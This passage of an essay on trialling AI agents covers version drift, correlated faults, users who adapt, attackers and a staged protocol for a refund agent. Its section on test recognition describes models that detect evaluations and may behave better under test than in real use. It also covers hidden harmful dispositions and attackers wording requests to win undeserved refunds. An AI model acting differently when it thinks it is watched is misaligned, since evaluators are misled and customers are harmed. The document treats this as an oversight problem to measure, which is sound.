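Investigators may not know that a model has been updated. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed.

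The obvious remedy is to freeze the agent's version, including its instructions, tools and settings, for the length of the trial. Kaplan's experiments show why settings matter. He trained copies of a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked questions that tested for problems such as self-interested behavior. When the model reasoned before answering, even a copy whose training advice was three-quarters harmful looked no worse than one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, the copies behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that did not appear in the trial.

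Freezing the agent during a trial has limits too. A security flaw may need fixing at once, and the tested version may be obsolete by the end of a long trial. OpenAI (2026) reports that repeated updates to its phone-support agent reduced handoffs to humans by 15 percentage points in 10 days. A trial of one fixed version could hardly evaluate changes made that quickly. Fewer handoffs may not mean better service, though. At Alibaba, handing a problem to a human preserved ratings when the agent couldn't solve it.

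The alternative is to retest after each update. Presence, OpenAI's product for building such agents, lets companies test a proposed change against the live version before a controlled release. Kaplan recommends giving both versions the same questions, running the unchanged version twice to see how much its results vary by chance, and stating how large a change the test could have missed.

Testing both versions of an agent on the same tasks takes far fewer runs than giving each version different tasks. Suppose the two versions get different results on 10 percent of tasks. Showing with 80 percent power that the new version is at most 2 percentage points worse would then take about 1,960 tasks, or 3,920 runs. If each version received different tasks and succeeded on 80 percent of them, it would take about 12,600 runs. But a retest covers only the kinds of tasks in the test set, and an update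 can cause problems on other kinds.

### When agents share faults or compete

All copies of an AI agent can make the same mistake on the same day, which two doctors rarely do. Suppose an agent misreads the refund rules whenever the shop runs a certain kind of sale, which happens about once every 90 days at unpredictable times. A 30-day trial has a 72 percent chance of including no such sale, whether it has 300 customers or 300,000, so investigators have to run the trial for longer or simulate unusual events. Keeping some of the work with human staff also prevents one fault from stopping the whole service.

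An agent can also help its user by taking something from people who don't have an agent. Suppose 200 people each want one of 100 concert tickets. Investigators give 100 of them a shopping agent, and those people get 70 of the tickets. The trial shows a large benefit, with a success rate of 70 percent for people with the agent and 30 percent for people without it. But if everyone had the agent, there would still be only 100 tickets, so the average success rate would be 50 percent, the same as before anyone had it.

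Agents will also increasingly deal with other companies' agents. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price drop on a television the user has bought, then starts a refund request once the user approves. A shop that tested its own refund agent before such assistants became common could later face many more requests, and different kinds of requests, than it did during the test.

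Investigators can sometimes solve this problem by randomizing groups that rarely interact, such as cities. For the tickets, this works only if each city has its own concert. Investigators can also randomize time periods, so that a whole city has the agent on some days and not on others. The effects of one day then have to fade before the next, which won't happen if customers tell their friends that the agent is generous.

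Like randomizing hospital wards, both approaches need more people than randomizing individuals does. With 500 customers per city each day and a correlation of just 0.01 between their outcomes, a trial needs about six times as many customers.

### Users who adapt and attackers who search

People may check an agent's first ten suggestions carefully and barely glance at the thousandth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance took such changes into account. It proposes measuring four effects. The table uses invented results from week four of a trial.

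| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Had it since week one | 74% |
| Had it for three weeks, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, from 70 to 80 percent. The habituation effect is a loss of 6 points, from 80 to 74. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 4 points, which an organization would get by giving everyone the tool permanently. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, so people have become worse at working alone.

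Wang and Baiocchi recommend a stepped double wedge design to measure all four. Investigators randomly assign some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others gain it or lose it on staggered dates. Alibaba could have learned about habituation by releasing its agent to the control group a few workers at a time.

A simpler trial randomizes whether the tool is used for each decision, so everyone uses it about half the time and never adapts as fully as they would in permanent use. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the tool more often as they use it more. If the tool is right 80 percent of the time and full use eventually raises agreement by 20 points, a long trial of this kind would understate the average benefit by 6 points. The same problem affects experiments that randomize which of an agent's actions a human reviews, because reviewers may grow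 careless as they see more correct actions.

A drawback of the double wedge is that only some participants contribute to each comparison. In the same model, it estimated the global effect more accurately only with more than about 175 people, or more than about 3,700 if the adaptation was a quarter as strong. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the tool gives a single recommendation and doesn't change, and they point out that neither assumption holds for large language models. If the agent and the user are learning about each other at the same time, the four comparisons still describe what happened, but they don't show which of the two changed.

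Attackers adapt too, and deliberately. If none of 3,000 ordinary customers in a trial makes an improper claim, the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 1,000, but only if future customers resemble those in the trial. Once an agent is handling large sums, someone may find wording that gets an undeserved refund and use it on 500 accounts. Investigators should pay testers to attack the agent before release, but the testers may miss attacks that a larger number of criminals would find. A cap on total losses limits the damage even from an attack that nobody predicted.

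### When a model can recognize a test

Early stages are informative only if the agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, while guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied also distinguished test prompts from real ones.

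A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and changes in behavior as separate questions. Kaplan cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. He also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

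If behavior does change, the test results can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 of 1,000 tasks that it treats as tests and in 20 of 1,000 that it treats as real, and that it classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. Investigators will see 2.9 errors per 1,000 test tasks, but customers will see 18.1 per 1,000 real ones. Running ten times as many tests would make the first estimate more precise without correcting this gap. Tests can also overstate the error rate because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may behave worse in a simulation that it recognizes as having no real consequences.

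A randomized release to real customers is less vulnerable because the tasks are real. Investigators can also compare the release's error rate with the rate in earlier tests and treat a large increase as a reason to stop. But a small release can't show how an agent would use permissions it doesn't yet have, which is another reason to grant the most consequential permissions last.

### An illustrative protocol for a refund agent

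The following protocol is an untested illustration with invented numbers. An online shop has 40 regions, each with its own support team and about 50 refund requests a day. Auditors who don't know who handled each request judge that staff get 90 percent of requests right. The shop will accept an agent that is up to 3 percentage points less accurate, because it would answer customers at any hour. A serious error means paying the wrong person, exceeding the refund limit or revealing another customer's data.

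| Stage | Sample size | Gate | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing while staff decide every request | 3,000 requests | No serious error, and a lower confidence bound above 87 percent correct | End the attempt at the first serious error |
| Randomized review: the agent handles refunds up to $50, and staff check its decisions on a random 80 percent of requests | 4,900 requests | Skipping review costs less than 3 points across the whole 95 percent interval, with no serious error | Pause after any serious error, or if unchecked requests do 1.645 standard errors worse at any of five looks |
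| Small randomized release: four regions switch at random between the agent and staff each day | 5,600 requests over 28 days | The agent is less than 3 points worse than staff across the whole interval, with no serious error | Pause after any serious error or $2,000 in wrongful refunds, or if the agent does 1.645 standard errors worse at any weekly look |
| Expansion: to 12 regions, then 40, with staff alone on a random 10 percent of days in each region | 13,000 requests per step | The same as for the small release | Pause after any serious error, and go back a step if a confidence sequence shows that the agent is worse than staff |

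**Shadow testing.** By the rule of three, if an agent handles 3,000 requests without a serious error, the shop can be about 95 percent confident that the agent's rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 still has a 5 percent chance of passing, and a higher chance if it can try again, so the shop should limit attempts and use new requests for each one. The shop should also hire testers to attack a copy of the agent during this stage.

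**Randomized review.** The shop randomizes by request, so staff check either all of the agent's decisions on a request or none. It can then measure the effect of review without modeling how one check affects the next. About 980 requests go unchecked. The shop should also plant some obviously wrong decisions among those that staff check. If staff approve them, review will look useless only because they aren't doing it properly. If auditors find many more errors in the unchecked requests than in shadow testing, the shop should pause even if the agent passes the gate, since the shadow results were evidently a poor guide.

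**Small randomized release.** The shop randomizes days within regions because the agent may change how staff treat other customers, as happened at Alibaba. If customers could be randomized individually, 3,140 requests would be enough. A correlation of 0.01 between requests in the same region on the same day raises that to about 4,700, and the 28-day schedule provides 5,600. An agent as good as staff would have about an 86 percent chance of meeting the margin, before allowing for early pauses. An agent one point worse would meet it only about half the time. The weekly checks have about a 12 percent chance of pausing an agent that is as good as staff, which is acceptable because staff can take over the same day.

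**Expansion.** Once most customers have the agent, staff still work without it on 10 percent of days to preserve a randomized comparison. That comparison needs about 13,000 requests, or roughly three weeks in 12 regions. The shop raises the $50 refund limit only after the agent has handled 30,000 requests in a row without a serious error, which would put the serious error rate below 1 in 10,000 for similar requests. It then returns to randomized review for the larger refunds, because the earlier results don't apply to them.

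After any update, the shop runs the old and new versions on the same 1,960 stored requests. If the new version passes, the shop repeats the small release and again compares the new version with staff rather than with the old version. An urgent security fix can go live immediately, but staff then check every refund until the retest is complete.
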